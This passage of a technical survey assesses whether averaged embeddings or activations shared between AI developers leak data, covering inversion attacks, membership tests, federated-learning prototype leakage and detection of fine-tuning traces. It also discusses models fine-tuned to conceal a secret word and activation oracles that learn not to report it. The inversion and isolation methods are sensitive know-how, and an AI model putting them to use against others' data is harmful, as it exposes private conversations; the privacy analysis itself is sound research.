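Noise gives less protection against ZSinvert than against Vec2Text. When Morris and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each number in GTR's embeddings, a measure of phrase overlap between Vec2Text's output and the original text fell to 13% of its value without noise. ZSinvert's token F1 hardly changed at that noise level. It fell to between 30 and 38 at 0.1, but that much noise also made GTR's embeddings useless for search. Rounding may have similar limits. Seputis and colleagues found that storing each number in 8 bits greatly reduced what Vec2Text recovered without harming search, but they did not retrain Vec2Text on rounded vectors or test ZSinvert.

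The noise results help estimate what an attacker could do with a vector isolated from two averages. Suppose a developer uses an encoder whose vectors have 768 numbers and a length of 1, adds one conversation to a batch of 100, and publishes the means before and after to four decimal places. Subtraction magnifies the rounding errors, but the recovered vector is off by only about 0.004 per number, well within the range that ZSinvert tolerated. With three decimal places, the error is about 0.04, which lies between the levels that Zhang and colleagues tested.

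### Vectors from inside a language model

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, under fairly general conditions, different prompts almost surely produce different vectors in a language model. Under these conditions, the model does not discard details of its input, even though its activations serve to predict the next token rather than to represent the meaning of a text, as an embedding model learns to do.

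Take two different prompts, s and s′, and let r(s; θ) be the last layer's vector for the last token of s when the model has weights θ. The squared distance between the two prompts' vectors is

h(θ) = |r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)|²

The prompts collide if h is 0. Each step a standard model takes to compute r is a real-analytic function of the weights (a strong form of smoothness), so h is real-analytic too. Such a function is either 0 everywhere or 0 only on a set that a randomly drawn point has probability 0 of landing in. Nikolaou and colleagues showed how to choose weights that make h nonzero, so h is not 0 everywhere. A model with random starting weights therefore gives the two prompts different values of r with probability 1.

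Training changes the weights, so the researchers also had to show that training does not move them into the thin set. A step of gradient descent, the basic training method, can stretch and bend a region of possible weights, but it cannot flatten the region into a thin set, except in cases that have probability 0. There are finitely many prompts up to a given length, so the result holds for all pairs of them at once.

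The theorem covers plain gradient descent in exact arithmetic. Developers use more elaborate training methods, and computers round numbers, so collisions remain conceivable. The researchers looked for them by comparing about five billion pairs of prompts in each of several models and found none. In the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair was 0.62 apart, far above the threshold of a millionth below which they would have counted a collision.

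Even if a vector belongs to only one prompt, an attacker still has to find that prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues built an algorithm called SIPIT to do this. It requires the model and the vectors for every token position in one layer. Each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the attacker can recover the prompt one token at a time. The attacker runs the model on candidates for the first token until one reproduces the first vector, then keeps that token and tries candidates for the second, and so on. A prompt of T tokens from a vocabulary of V takes at most T × V trials.

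SIPIT used the model's gradients to decide which candidate tokens to try first, so it had to try far fewer. On a version of Mistral 7B with a vocabulary of 32,000 and weights stored in 4 bits each, it tried about 0.2% of the vocabulary per position, or roughly 60 tokens. It recovered every token of the 50 test prompts, and it did the same on Llama 3.1 8B. Unlike Vec2Text, SIPIT does not rely on the text being plausible. On GPT-2 Small, an older and much smaller model, it recovered all 100 prompts exactly, including the 10 that were random strings of tokens.

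A developer who reduces each conversation to one vector releases far less than SIPIT needs. An attacker who has only the last token's vector for a ten-token prompt cannot confirm the first token without also guessing the other nine, and a vocabulary of 32,000 allows about 10⁴⁵ such prompts. Nikolaou and colleagues left the search for an efficient method in this case to future work. Someone with the model might be able to train an inverter like Vec2Text on last-token vectors. Of the encoders that Zhang and colleagues attacked with ZSinvert, one built from the language model Qwen had the highest leakage rate on the Enron emails, 92%. But its makers had trained it further to produce good embeddings, so its vectors may be easier to invert than ordinary activations.

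### Longer prompts and attackers without the weights

*Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks on much longer prompts, also using a vector for every token. When the attacker has the model's weights, the attack starts from arbitrary input vectors and adjusts them until the model produces the observed activations. It then replaces each input vector with the nearest token in the model's vocabulary.

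Later layers were harder to invert. On Llama 2 7B, with prompts of up to 63 tokens, the attacks recovered 53% of prompts exactly from layer 2, 32% from layer 16 and 4% from the last of the 32 layers. Even for the last layer, token F1 was 56. For a medical question of 4,112 tokens, the attack reached a token F1 of 87 from the middle layer of Llama 3 8B. Errors typically replaced a word with a similar one, such as "boyfriend" for "friend", or inserted stray characters. Qwen2.5-Coder, a programming model, was even easier to invert, and the researchers recovered about half of the long coding prompts exactly.

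An attacker without the weights can instead train an inverter if it can get the model's activations for its own texts. For Llama 3.1 8B, this method exactly recovered 61% of short instructions but none of the prompts in another collection, which averaged 177 tokens. Dong and colleagues trained an inverter for a model with 70 billion weights on fewer than 9,500 texts. The inverter reached a token F1 of 91 on long questions about mental health and 60 on coding prompts, which were less like the training texts.

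A rival with an ordinary customer account does not see these activations. It could try to plant known conversations in the other developer's batches and isolate their vectors, but it would need thousands of such conversations and would get one vector per conversation rather than one per token.

Dong and colleagues also examined targets that are fine-tuned versions of a public model. They trained the public model to imitate the target's activations, then ran the attack that requires weights using the imitation's weights in place of the target's. On mental-health questions, the best token F1 was 43, compared with over 90 when they had the right weights. Small differences between models can make this attack much less accurate, so keeping a fine-tuned model's weights secret helps against it.

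*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, July 2026) examined where such attacks fail. The attacker had the weights of GPT-2 Small and the last-layer vectors for every position of ten-token prompts. The paper's method recovered 67% of prompts exactly, and 97.5% when it searched longer and checked up to 10,000 candidates for each token instead of 2,000. Most of its errors involved common function words, and it recovered content words almost perfectly. The attacker can also detect errors without knowing the original text, because a wrong token makes the model's vectors visibly diverge from the target. In a comparison on 100 prompts, SIPIT recovered every prompt and was at least 27 times as fast as the paper's method.

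| Experiment | Model | What the attacker has besides a vector for every token | Prompt length in tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nikolaou and colleagues | GPT-2 Small | Weights | 20 | 100% exact |
| Nikolaou and colleagues | Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, stored in 4 bits | Weights | 10 | 100% exact |
| Dong and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, layer 16 | Weights | Up to 63 | 32% exact |
| Dong and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, layer 16 | Weights | 4,112 | Token F1 of 87 |
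| Dong and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16 | Activations for its own texts | 26 on average | 61% exact |
| Dong and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16 | Activations for its own texts | 177 on average | None exact, token F1 of 73 |
| Słowikowski and Majewski | GPT-2 Small, last layer | Weights | 10 | 97.5% exact |

### Translating vectors from an unknown model

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, showed that outsiders can interpret vectors from a text encoder even when its developer keeps the encoder secret. Their method, vec2vec, translates vectors from an unknown encoder into the space of a known one. The attacker never runs the unknown encoder but needs a large collection of vectors from each encoder. The two collections can come from entirely different texts.

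Vec2vec can translate vectors between encoders because different encoders tend to arrange texts in similar patterns. If two emails about invoices are close together in one encoder's space and far from a recipe, the same is usually true in the other's. Vec2vec trains a neural network to meet three conditions together. A second network should be unable to distinguish translated vectors from real ones, translating a vector there and back should return the original, and translation should preserve the similarities between pairs of vectors.

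Jha and colleagues trained the translator on a million vectors from each encoder. They then translated the vectors of new texts and found the nearest match for each among 8,192 vectors from the known encoder. The match belonged to the right text in 82% to 100% of cases, depending on the pair of encoders. Accuracy was much lower for hospital notes, which differ from the Wikipedia-based training texts. For these notes, it ranged from 1% to 60% between encoders built on different base models.

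Once the vectors are in a known space, the attacker can use ZSinvert to recover text from them. For the best pair of encoders, GPT-4o judged that the recovered text revealed information about 80% of 50 Enron emails. An email to John about the day's trades came out as a fragment about future transactions and "John G". Names and subjects can therefore leak even when the attacker has no access to the encoder.

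However, vec2vec needs many vectors. In a test with one pair of encoders, accuracy fell from 92% to 81% when the number of vectors from the unknown encoder was reduced to 50,000, and to 1% with 10,000. A developer that released one mean a week would take about 960 years to publish 50,000, and these would be averages rather than vectors of single texts. A leak of a developer's stored conversation vectors would be a more realistic source. Jha and colleagues tested only embedding models, so it is also unclear how well the method would work on activations from commercial language models. When they translated to or from CLIP, an encoder trained on both images and text, accuracy ranged from almost zero to 72%.

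A simpler method does at least as well as vec2vec for most pairs of text encoders. *mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) restricts the translation to a linear map, which is close to a rotation. It groups each encoder's vectors into about 20 clusters and averages each cluster. It then pairs one encoder's averages with the other's so that the similarities within each set agree as closely as possible, and uses these pairs as landmarks to match individual vectors roughly. Finally, it fits a rotation and improves it by repeatedly matching nearby vectors. With about 26,000 vectors from each encoder, accuracy was 96% to 100%. The calculation took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, compared with at least a day on a graphics processor for vec2vec.

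A developer that publishes separate means for phishing, malware and other subjects is releasing something similar to these cluster averages. Dar also tried a variant in which the initial fit uses only the averages, and it worked after the usual refinement, though Dar tested it less thoroughly. But 20 pairs of averages can determine a rotation in at most 20 of the 768 directions in these encoders' spaces, and the refinement needs vectors of individual texts to determine the rest. A rival with only a few dozen means could perhaps match them to subjects in its own model, but it could not translate a conversation's vector accurately.

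### From one vector to an average

All of these attacks start from the vectors of individual texts, and mixing in even a few unrelated conversations makes the problem considerably harder. Suppose that each conversation's vector has length 1 after subtracting the population mean, and that unrelated conversations are roughly at right angles. For an attacker who wants one conversation from a batch of two, the other adds an error of length 1. The noise that ZSinvert tolerated on GTR's embeddings, 0.01 per number, has a length of only about 0.28. In a batch of 100, the other 99 conversations add up to an error of length about 10. An inverter given such an average would search for one text that fits it, and that text might describe the batch's general subject without resembling any conversation in it.

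The proof by Nikolaou and colleagues compares single prompts, so it does not show that different batches have different means, let alone that anyone could recover a batch from its mean.

Averaging has little effect, however, if the conversations in a batch are nearly identical. The mean of 100 copies of one phishing prompt is the vector of that prompt, and if the copies differ only in the victim's name, the mean is still close to each copy's vector. Anyone who has the encoder could then try to recover the template with Vec2Text or ZSinvert, however large the batch is.

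## Experiments on averages shared in federated learning

In federated learning, several organisations train a model together without pooling their records. Usually a central server sends everyone the current model, each participant trains it on its own data, and the server averages the results. In a variant called prototype sharing, participants also send the mean feature vector, or prototype, of each class in their data. In some versions they send only the prototypes. Of the methods that have been tested, prototype sharing is the closest to the exchange that AI developers might set up.

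### How participants use the means

Participant i runs its records of class j through φ, the part of its model that computes feature vectors, and averages the results to get the class mean Cᵢⱼ. The server averages the participants' means for each class and sends back the results. In the next round, each participant trains its model to classify correctly and to keep its own class means close to the shared ones.

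This extra training goal makes the models gradually place the same class in the same region of the feature space. AI developers are unlikely to retrain their commercial models to match where a rival's model places each class.

### Sharing means to detect network intrusions

*PROTEAN* (Chennoufi, Han and colleagues, 2025) used prototypes to share knowledge about cyberattacks. An organisation that has never seen a type of attack receives the mean vector for that type from organisations that have. The researchers simulated ten organisations by dividing up two public datasets of network traffic, one from industrial devices and one from a 5G test network. In each round, every organisation sent one mean vector per attack type and all the weights of its detection model, a small neural network.

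One participant had no examples of four of the attack types. A detector trained only on that participant's data caught none of them. After joint training, the detector recognised 77% of the reconnaissance traffic and over 99% of each of the other three types.

The shared means account for only part of PROTEAN's accuracy. On the industrial data, PROTEAN reached an average accuracy per attack type of 93% to 94%, compared with 87% to 90% for a method that shared weights but no means and 57% to 65% for one that shared means but no weights. Chennoufi and colleagues explain that without shared weights, the participants' models diverge and their means no longer align. Developers who exchanged means of their own models' activations would have the same problem.

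Sharing the weights also gives the server φ, so it can try to work backwards from a mean. Chennoufi and colleagues tested a server that follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can. For each class, it searches for an input x̂ that makes

|φ(x̂) − Cᵢⱼ|²

as small as possible. The researchers then measured the mean squared error between x̂ and the participant's average record for that class. The table also gives the error for random guesses at the average record.

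| Dataset | Error of the attack | Error of random guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial devices | 74 | 1,113 |
| 5G network | 67 | 1,380 |

The attack therefore reduced the error to about a fifteenth on one dataset and a twentieth on the other. Chennoufi and colleagues acknowledge that this is a leak and that adding noise only reduced it. But they argue that the attack can recover at most the average profile of a class of attacks, and they conclude that sharing prototypes does not reveal sensitive features of the training data.

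The experiment can't support the second half of that conclusion. The researchers compared x̂ only with the class average, so they would not have noticed if it closely matched a particular record. They did not test whether the server could tell if a given record was in the average. Their attack also didn't use the changes training had made to the participants' weights, although the server also receives the weights, which can reveal more about individual records than the means do.

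However, random guessing is an easy baseline to beat. A server operator who already knows what a flood of connection requests looks like could guess the average profile fairly well without receiving a mean, so comparing against random guessing may overstate how much the mean helped.

### When the class is a single incident

A class average reveals little about any one record if the class has thousands of varied records. But if a participant has seen an attack only once, the "class representative" that the server recovers is a reconstruction of that incident. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also warn, in *Taming Noise-Induced Prototype Degradation for Privacy-Preserving Personalized Federated Fine-Tuning*, that means of small samples can closely resemble individual records.

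Rare incidents are the main reason for sharing in PROTEAN, since an organisation that has seen plenty of examples can train its own detector. But Chennoufi and colleagues report the reconstruction error averaged over all of a participant's classes, which could easily hide an almost perfect reconstruction of a class with three records.

AI developers would face this problem with unusual misuse. If one customer asked a model about a particular pathogen in three conversations, and the developer released the mean of their feature vectors as a separate class, recipients might learn the subject and some of the wording. A mean for 10,000 ordinary phishing conversations would mostly show them what phishing looks like.

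The label on a mean also reveals information, even if nobody tries to invert the mean. A company that submits a mean for data theft has presumably suffered data theft, and one that has never submitted such a mean may not have noticed any. The coordinator of an AI exchange could likewise see which kinds of misuse each developer had detected, and roughly when.

### Attempts to recover images

Most other tests of shared means use images. In *Stabilizing and Improving Federated Learning with Non-IID Data and Client Dropout*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2023) tried three inversion methods on class means from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles. Two train a network to turn feature vectors back into images, and the third adapts an attack on gradients. All three produced pictures with no recognisable content.

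Xu and colleagues suggest three reasons: a feature vector holds much less information than a gradient, averaging hides the characteristics of individual images, and the network's many nonlinear steps are hard to reverse. These are plausible, but the experiment does not separate their effects. In the paper's main setup, each participant had 500 images in a class. As with text, a single input that an attack finds to fit such an average need not match any of the originals.

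In *Federated Class-Incremental Learning with Hierarchical Generative Prototypes*, Salami, Buzzega and colleagues (2024) designed a system in which participants send the mean of each class's feature vectors and the variance in each position. The server uses both to generate artificial feature vectors for training. To test the system's privacy, the researchers searched for an image that would produce one of these artificial vectors and got shapeless noise. But the vector was randomly generated and did not come from a real image, so even a perfect inversion would not have recovered a participant's picture.

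In another test, they tried to reconstruct a real training image from its own feature vector, and again recovered almost nothing. This test involved no averaging, so it must have failed because the inversion method was inadequate or because this network is hard to invert. Either reason would also be enough to explain the failure on the artificial vector. Inversion methods for text, such as Vec2Text, work well on single vectors, so the failures on images are weak evidence that averages of conversations would be safe.

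Researchers disagree about the risk. Xu and colleagues say that sharing prototypes will not leak much information about the raw data. *PPFPL* (2025) says that traditional attacks cannot recover training data from prototypes, but it cites a newer inversion attack that can, and concludes that prototypes need protection.

### Testing for membership

Salami and colleagues also ran a membership test. The attacker has a participant's mean and variances for one class, and feature vectors from images of that class, some of which belong to the participant and the rest to others. The attacker ranks the vectors by how well they fit the mean. The researchers measured success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen member ranks above a randomly chosen outsider. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

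With about 15 images per mean, the best attack reached an AUC of 0.85 and caught 30% of members at a 1% false-alarm rate. On another dataset, with about 160 images per mean, the best AUC was 0.56 and the attack caught 3.4% of members. Salami and colleagues point out that the attacker missed at least 70% of members in the first case. But random guessing would have caught only 1%, and a developer would not want a rival to identify 30% of the conversations in a batch.

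The result for the larger groups is less reassuring than it looks, because Salami and colleagues used an attack weaker than the basic test on a mean. Their attacker has no reference set and only measures how close the candidate is to the mean.

A short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose again that the d positions are independent and have variance 1. The squared distance |x − m|² then averages d(1 − 1/n) for a member and d(1 + 1/n) for an outsider, and in both cases its standard deviation is about √(2d). The two groups are therefore separated by

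√(2d)/n

standard deviations, compared with √(d/n) for the basic test. With the 768 numbers in these feature vectors and 160 images per mean, the separation is 0.24, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.57. This is about what the researchers measured. The basic test would have a separation of 2.2 and an AUC of 0.94. Correlations between the positions would lower that figure, but a participant with its own images of the same class could use them as a reference set and probably do much better than 0.57.

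The length of the vectors also matters. Xu and colleagues used a small network. If its feature vectors have 128 numbers, the basic test on a mean of 500 images has a separation of only 0.5, compared with 2.9 for a developer averaging 500 conversations with vectors of 4,096 numbers. Even a well-designed membership test could fail on a network this small, and that failure would not show that the larger vectors are safe.

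### Recognising whose mean it is

In *FedHide*, Park and Yun (2024) studied participants who each hold data from a single class, often recordings or photographs of one person. Each participant's prototype is a vector learned during training that stays close to the feature vectors of its data, and it can be used to identify that person by voice or face.

Park and Yun defined a measure of leakage for this case. The attacker has everyone's true prototypes and compares each shared vector with all of them. If the closest match belongs to the person who shared the vector, the prototype has leaked. Participants who share their true prototypes have a leakage of 100% by definition.

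To reduce leakage, FedHide blends each prototype with the average of the most similar vectors that other participants have shared:

shared vector = α × own prototype + (1 − α) × average of K neighbours

The method scales the average to length 1 before blending, then scales the result to length 1. The table compares this method with adding random noise to each of the 512 positions. It gives the trained model's accuracy for images and, for voices, the error rate in verifying a speaker, where lower is better.

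| What participants share | Image accuracy | Image leakage | Voice error | Voice leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True prototype | 57.8% | 100% | 12.3% | 100% |
| Prototype with noise of 0.2 per position | 24.7% | 59.9% | 18.1% | 34.1% |
| Blend, α = 0.1, K = 10 | 57.5% | 39.2% | 11.9% | 27.8% |
| Blend, α = 0.01, K = 20 | 57.6% | 4.3% | 15.0% | 0.8% |

Noise of 0.2 per position has a total length of about 4.5, compared with 1 for the prototype. The attacker still picked the right class out of 100 for 60% of the image prototypes. This task only required matching each vector against a short list, which is much easier than reconstructing what the vector represents.

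AI developers would exchange summaries largely to do this kind of matching, so blending each campaign with its nearest neighbours would make the summaries more private but less useful. Blending works in FedHide because participants only need to learn which regions of the feature space to avoid.

The low leakage figures also depend on the attacker only looking for the closest match. Everyone can see the neighbours' shared vectors, so an attacker who works out which ones went into a blend can subtract their average and scale up what remains. Park and Yun acknowledge that an attacker who monitors the messages might recover true prototypes in this way, and that they have no proof of privacy.

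### Why averaged gradients reveal more

The strongest attacks in federated learning use gradients. A gradient measures how a small change to each weight in a model would change the model's error on some data. Participants can average their gradients over many records before sending them, much as a developer would average feature vectors.

In *Inverting Gradients*, Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020) recovered images from such averages. Their attacker, who has the model and the gradient, starts with arbitrary images and computes the gradient they would produce. The attacker then adjusts the images until that gradient points in the same direction as the real one, while favouring smooth pictures over grainy ones. From a gradient averaged over 100 small images, most reconstructions were unrecognisable, but several clearly showed the original object. Geiping and colleagues had expected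 averaging to blur all the images about equally.

The structure of a gradient explains why this is possible. A fully connected layer, a standard part of neural networks, takes an input vector x and computes outputs y = Wx + b. If gᵢ is the rate at which the error changes with output i, the gradient for row i of the weight matrix W is gᵢx, and the gradient for the bias bᵢ is gᵢ. An attacker with the gradient for a single record can therefore divide the first by the second to get x, the exact feature vector that entered the layer, as long as gᵢ is not zero. Geiping and colleagues conclude that for a classifier ending in such a layer, recovering an input from its gradient is strictly easier than recovering it from its feature vector.

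For a batch of n records, the gradient for row i becomes

(1/n) Σ gᵢⱼ xⱼ

where j runs over the records. This is a weighted mixture of all the inputs. Each row of W has its own set of weights, so a layer with 1,000 outputs gives the attacker 1,000 different mixtures of the same inputs. A mean vector is one mixture, in which every record has the weight 1/n.

Kariyappa, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Cocktail Party Attack*, compare the rows to microphones at a party. Each microphone picks up all the speakers at different volumes, and with enough recordings a computer can separate the voices. For example, suppose two rows mix the vectors (4, 1, 0) and (2, 3, 0) from the first section's toy example. One row is half the first vector plus one and a half times the second, or (5, 5, 0). The other is the first vector minus the second, or (2, −2, 0). Adding one and a half times the second row to the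 first row gives (8, 2, 0), which is twice the first vector. Subtracting the second row from the first vector then gives the second vector.

A real attacker does not know the mixing weights, so Kariyappa and colleagues estimated how to undo the mixing with independent component analysis, a standard method for separating signals. The sum of many independent signals is close to normally distributed, so the method searches for combinations of the mixtures that differ from one another and whose values are as far from normal as possible. When a network processes an image through other layers before a fully connected layer, the attack recovers the feature vectors that enter the fully connected layer and then inverts each one to get an image. It produced recognisable images from batches of up to 1,024.

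A single mean vector cannot be separated into the individual vectors behind it without further information. Releasing means from several layers of the same model would not help, because every conversation has the same weight in each mean. But a developer could provide the mixtures that separation needs by publishing many means of overlapping groups. Once separated, the vectors could be inverted just as in federated learning.

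Suppose a developer has flagged 12 phishing conversations, 11 of them in English, and releases the mean feature vector of all 12 and the mean of the 11 in English. Twelve times the first mean minus eleven times the second is the vector of the only conversation in another language. Breakdowns by country, account age and type of victim would add means over other subsets of the conversations. An attacker would need about 100 sufficiently different means to separate a whole batch of 100 conversations, but only two to isolate a conversation that is alone in its category.

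### Merging the summaries of several sites

If the coordinator sees only a combined result, each record is hidden among those of all the participants. Faes, van den Berg and Amir Haeri (2026) measured this effect in *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data*, using gene activity in the blood cells of 261 people, 162 of whom had lupus. They wanted to let hospitals find patterns of immune activity together without sharing data on patients' cells.

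Each person's data is a row of 16,500 numbers, one for each combination of 11 cell types and 1,500 genes. Each hospital summarises its patients by the ten directions in which their rows vary most. The coordinator combines the hospitals' directions into ten for all the patients. To test whether someone was in the data, the attacker measures how much of that person's row the released directions fail to capture. People whose data helped determine the directions tend to fit them better.

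The attack had an AUC of 0.91 against the hospitals' separate summaries and 0.61 against the merged one. A hospital's own summary leaked more when it covered fewer people, and the AUC rose from 0.61 at 130 people per hospital to 0.98 at 20. Faes and colleagues tested the attack on equal numbers of members and outsiders, so the merged summary probably also described about 130 people. If so, merging protected people about as well as a single hospital's summary of that size, and the benefit came simply from the larger group.

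Merging did not remove information about groups. A classifier that used people's positions along the merged directions predicted their self-reported ancestry with an AUC of 0.81 and their sex with an AUC of 0.65. An attacker needs a person's own gene data to compute those positions, so the summary alone does not reveal anyone's ancestry. But the released directions still partly track ancestry, which a hospital might not realise when it agrees to share them.

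These AUCs do not apply directly to mean vectors, because ten directions contain ten times as many numbers as one mean. Each hospital in this system also sends the coordinator the mean of its patients' rows and the number of patients, but Faes and colleagues did not attack those means. The means could be very revealing, because each contains 16,500 numbers and may cover as few as 20 people, although the activity of many genes is correlated.

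AI developers could benefit from merging their averages in the same way. If ten developers each contributed the mean of 100 conversations and the coordinator saw only the overall mean, the separation between members and outsiders would fall from 6.4 to 2.0 under the ideal conditions of the basic test. However, the coordinator could not then tell whether two developers had encountered the same campaign. If only two of the ten had seen it, their vectors would make up a fifth of the total, mixed with eight unrelated ones.

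## Experiments on inferring facts about the source model

A mean of a model's own activations depends on the model as well as on the conversations. A recipient might use the mean to learn how large the model is, what its developer fine-tuned it on, or which earlier model it came from. Developers who use a common public encoder mostly avoid this risk.

If a developer shares the average vector from a layer of its model unchanged, recipients can learn the model's width without an attack by counting the vector's entries. Each layer of a standard language model has roughly 12d² weights, where d is the width, so anyone who also knows the number of layers can estimate the model's size. A label such as "layer 16, the middle layer" would reveal the number of layers. A width of 4,096 and 32 layers gives 12 × 32 × 4,096², or about 6.4 billion weights. Llama 2 7B has these dimensions and just under 7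 billion weights. The formula does not work for models that use only some of their weights for each token. A developer can conceal the width by multiplying every vector by a fixed matrix that converts it to an agreed length.

### Traces of fine-tuning

The most direct evidence that averages can reveal a model's training comes from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025). It covers 33 models with 1 to 32 billion weights, each fine-tuned on narrow material. Twenty had learned false facts, for example about baking cakes, from invented documents. Six had learned to give dangerous advice on medicine, money or sport, and six to play a game in which the model hints at a secret word without saying it. The last had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers.

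The researchers ran 10,000 unrelated texts through each model and through the version from before fine-tuning. For each text x they computed the difference between the two models' middle-layer vectors,

δ(x) = h_tuned(x) − h_original(x)

and then averaged the differences over all the texts, separately for each of the first five token positions. The texts had nothing to do with the fine-tuning, so one might expect an uninformative average. But fine-tuning had shifted the vectors in much the same direction whatever the text was about.

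To find out what this direction meant, the researchers used Patchscope. They gave a model a prompt in which each word is followed by an arrow and the same word again, inserted the average difference at the end, and looked at which words the model predicted next. For the cat-loving model, the top predictions included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Depending on the model and the type of fine-tuning, 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant at the most informative position. The researchers also steered the fine-tuned model by adding a multiple of the average difference to its activations while it answered ordinary requests. When they asked the steered cat-loving model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its reply included "a cozy cat coffee".

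Minder and colleagues then gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model had been trained for. Another model graded its answers from 1 to 5. For comparison, other agents received only ordinary responses from the models.

| What the agent received | Further prompts it could send | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results from the average differences | 0 | 82% of models | 24% |
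| Results from the average differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

Even a vague guess can get a grade of 2. If a model had learned invented facts about productivity at Mercedes, for example, the guess "business strategy" would get a 2. The agent that sent no prompts still relied on steered answers, which require the fine-tuned model's weights to produce.

A developer in an exchange would share an average, not a difference between two models. When the researchers applied Patchscope to the fine-tuned models' averages without subtracting anything, they generally found far fewer relevant words. However, they could still read relevant words directly from the average of a version of Gemma 3 1B in which fine-tuning had changed all the weights instead of training a small add-on.

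The attacker also does not need the model's immediate predecessor. For ten of the false-fact models, the researchers instead subtracted the averages of an earlier version, from before chat training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The trace was weaker, but the agent's grades were not significantly different. Traces also appeared at later positions, up to the 128th token, though they were generally less informative there. Later positions matter because developers might average over a whole conversation.

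Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training text concerns cakes, a model can reduce its errors by always slightly favouring cakes. To test this, they used three of the base models and replaced the part of each fine-tuned model's activations along the average difference with the corresponding part from the original. All three then predicted the fine-tuning texts less well. Two of them predicted ordinary web text better, as expected if the shift had been harming predictions on other subjects.

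This explanation suggests mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data as a remedy. With 40,000 false-fact documents, adding one ordinary text for every ten made the traces much harder to read. With equal amounts of each, no agent averaged a grade above 2. The models also learned the false facts less well, considerably so for Llama 3.2 1B. Mixing was less effective for the models that gave dangerous advice. On those models, agents with the average differences still did better than agents that could send 50 prompts.

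Ordinary chat training left little or no readable trace. Commercial models go through long and varied training, so this result is probably a better guide to them than the 91% figure.

However, a trace may identify a subject even if nobody can describe the trace in words. In *The Illusion of Expertise*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied models that process both images and text, fine-tuned for biomedicine, food, or satellite and aerial images. Minder and colleagues had examined models for the same three domains and found almost no relevant words in the average differences. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues instead compared whole difference vectors. They had four traces for each domain, each from a different random seed, and assigned each trace to the domain with the closest average, computed using only the other seeds. All twelve assignments were correct, whereas a method based on the words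 the traces promoted got none right.

The test used only twelve traces and three possible domains, and the researchers say that its result should not be treated as an error rate. The method also requires reference traces for every candidate subject, from models fine-tuned from the same original model, so it cannot identify a subject the attacker has not considered. But a rival often has a short list of suspicions, such as whether a developer is building a legal or a medical product, and the method is suited to checking such a list.

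Mixing in general material also looked less effective in the vision-language study. When half of the biomedical model's training data was general, the trace was only 5% shorter at its strongest point. However, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues measured the trace's length, while Minder and colleagues tested whether it was legible, and a trace can lose its recognisable words and remain long. Penalising the gap between the fine-tuned and original models' average activations during training worked far better, shortening the trace by a factor of 20 to 64 at the layer where the researchers applied the penalty. But the strongest trace moved to a later layer, so a developer would have to apply the penalty to every layer whose activations it might share.

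### Asking a model what a vector means

Patchscope produces a list of words that somebody has to interpret. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about activation vectors in plain sentences. An Activation Oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the source model. Its prompt contains placeholder tokens followed by a question, such as whether the text behind the vectors is positive. At each placeholder, the software adds the vector v to the oracle's own activation h, after scaling v to the same length:

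h′ = h + |h| · v/|v|

The oracles learned from about a million examples. Some were questions about hidden instructions that a model had received, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and others required the oracle to predict the words before or after the point where the vectors came from. Training took ten hours on one graphics processor for a model with 8 billion weights, and 90 hours for one with 70 billion.

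The oracles were trained only on activations from the original models, but they could also interpret activations from fine-tuned copies. For models trained to hint at a secret word, an oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the models' internals. In another test, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on facts about invented people and gave the oracles activations from prompts that mentioned only a person's name. Oracles for three open models answered about 14% of questions about the person correctly, and one for Claude Haiku 3.5 answered 35%. The answers were not in the prompts, so the oracles must have obtained them from traces that the fine-tuning left in the activations.

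Karvonen and colleagues also gave oracles difference vectors like those of Minder and colleagues, taken from models that had learned to give dangerous advice. Half of these models' training data was ordinary chat. The oracles' average grade was about 2 out of 5, the same as with Patchscope and steering, so the subject of the fine-tuning was often still recognisable despite the ordinary chat.

An attacker would have trouble knowing when to believe an oracle. The researchers report that oracles often guess wrong and do not express uncertainty. The researchers can count the correct guesses because they know the secret word, but an attacker would get answers that are right perhaps a fifth of the time and could not tell from the answers alone which ones were right. It could check some of them by questioning the model through a customer account.

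Oracles can also have blind spots. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to conceal one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon", and trained oracles on the activations of different copies. The oracle trained on the leaf model was especially bad at finding "leaf", though they had expected it to be especially good. The table shows the results for models that gave hints and had trained only on the game.

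| Model whose activations the oracle was trained on | Exact word recovered | Word or a close associate recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94% | 99% |
| Model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| Model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

A simple classifier could still identify the model's hidden word from the oracle's internal activations. When the researchers undid training's changes to some of the oracle's middle layers, the oracle became more likely to name the word. It had apparently learned not to report something present in all its training examples.

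In an exchange, this blind spot would harm the developer more than the attacker. Before sharing a mean, a developer might train an oracle on its own deployed model to check what the mean reveals. That oracle could miss a trait that is present in all of the model's activations. A rival who knew that the developer had started from a public model would train an oracle on that model instead and would not have this blind spot.

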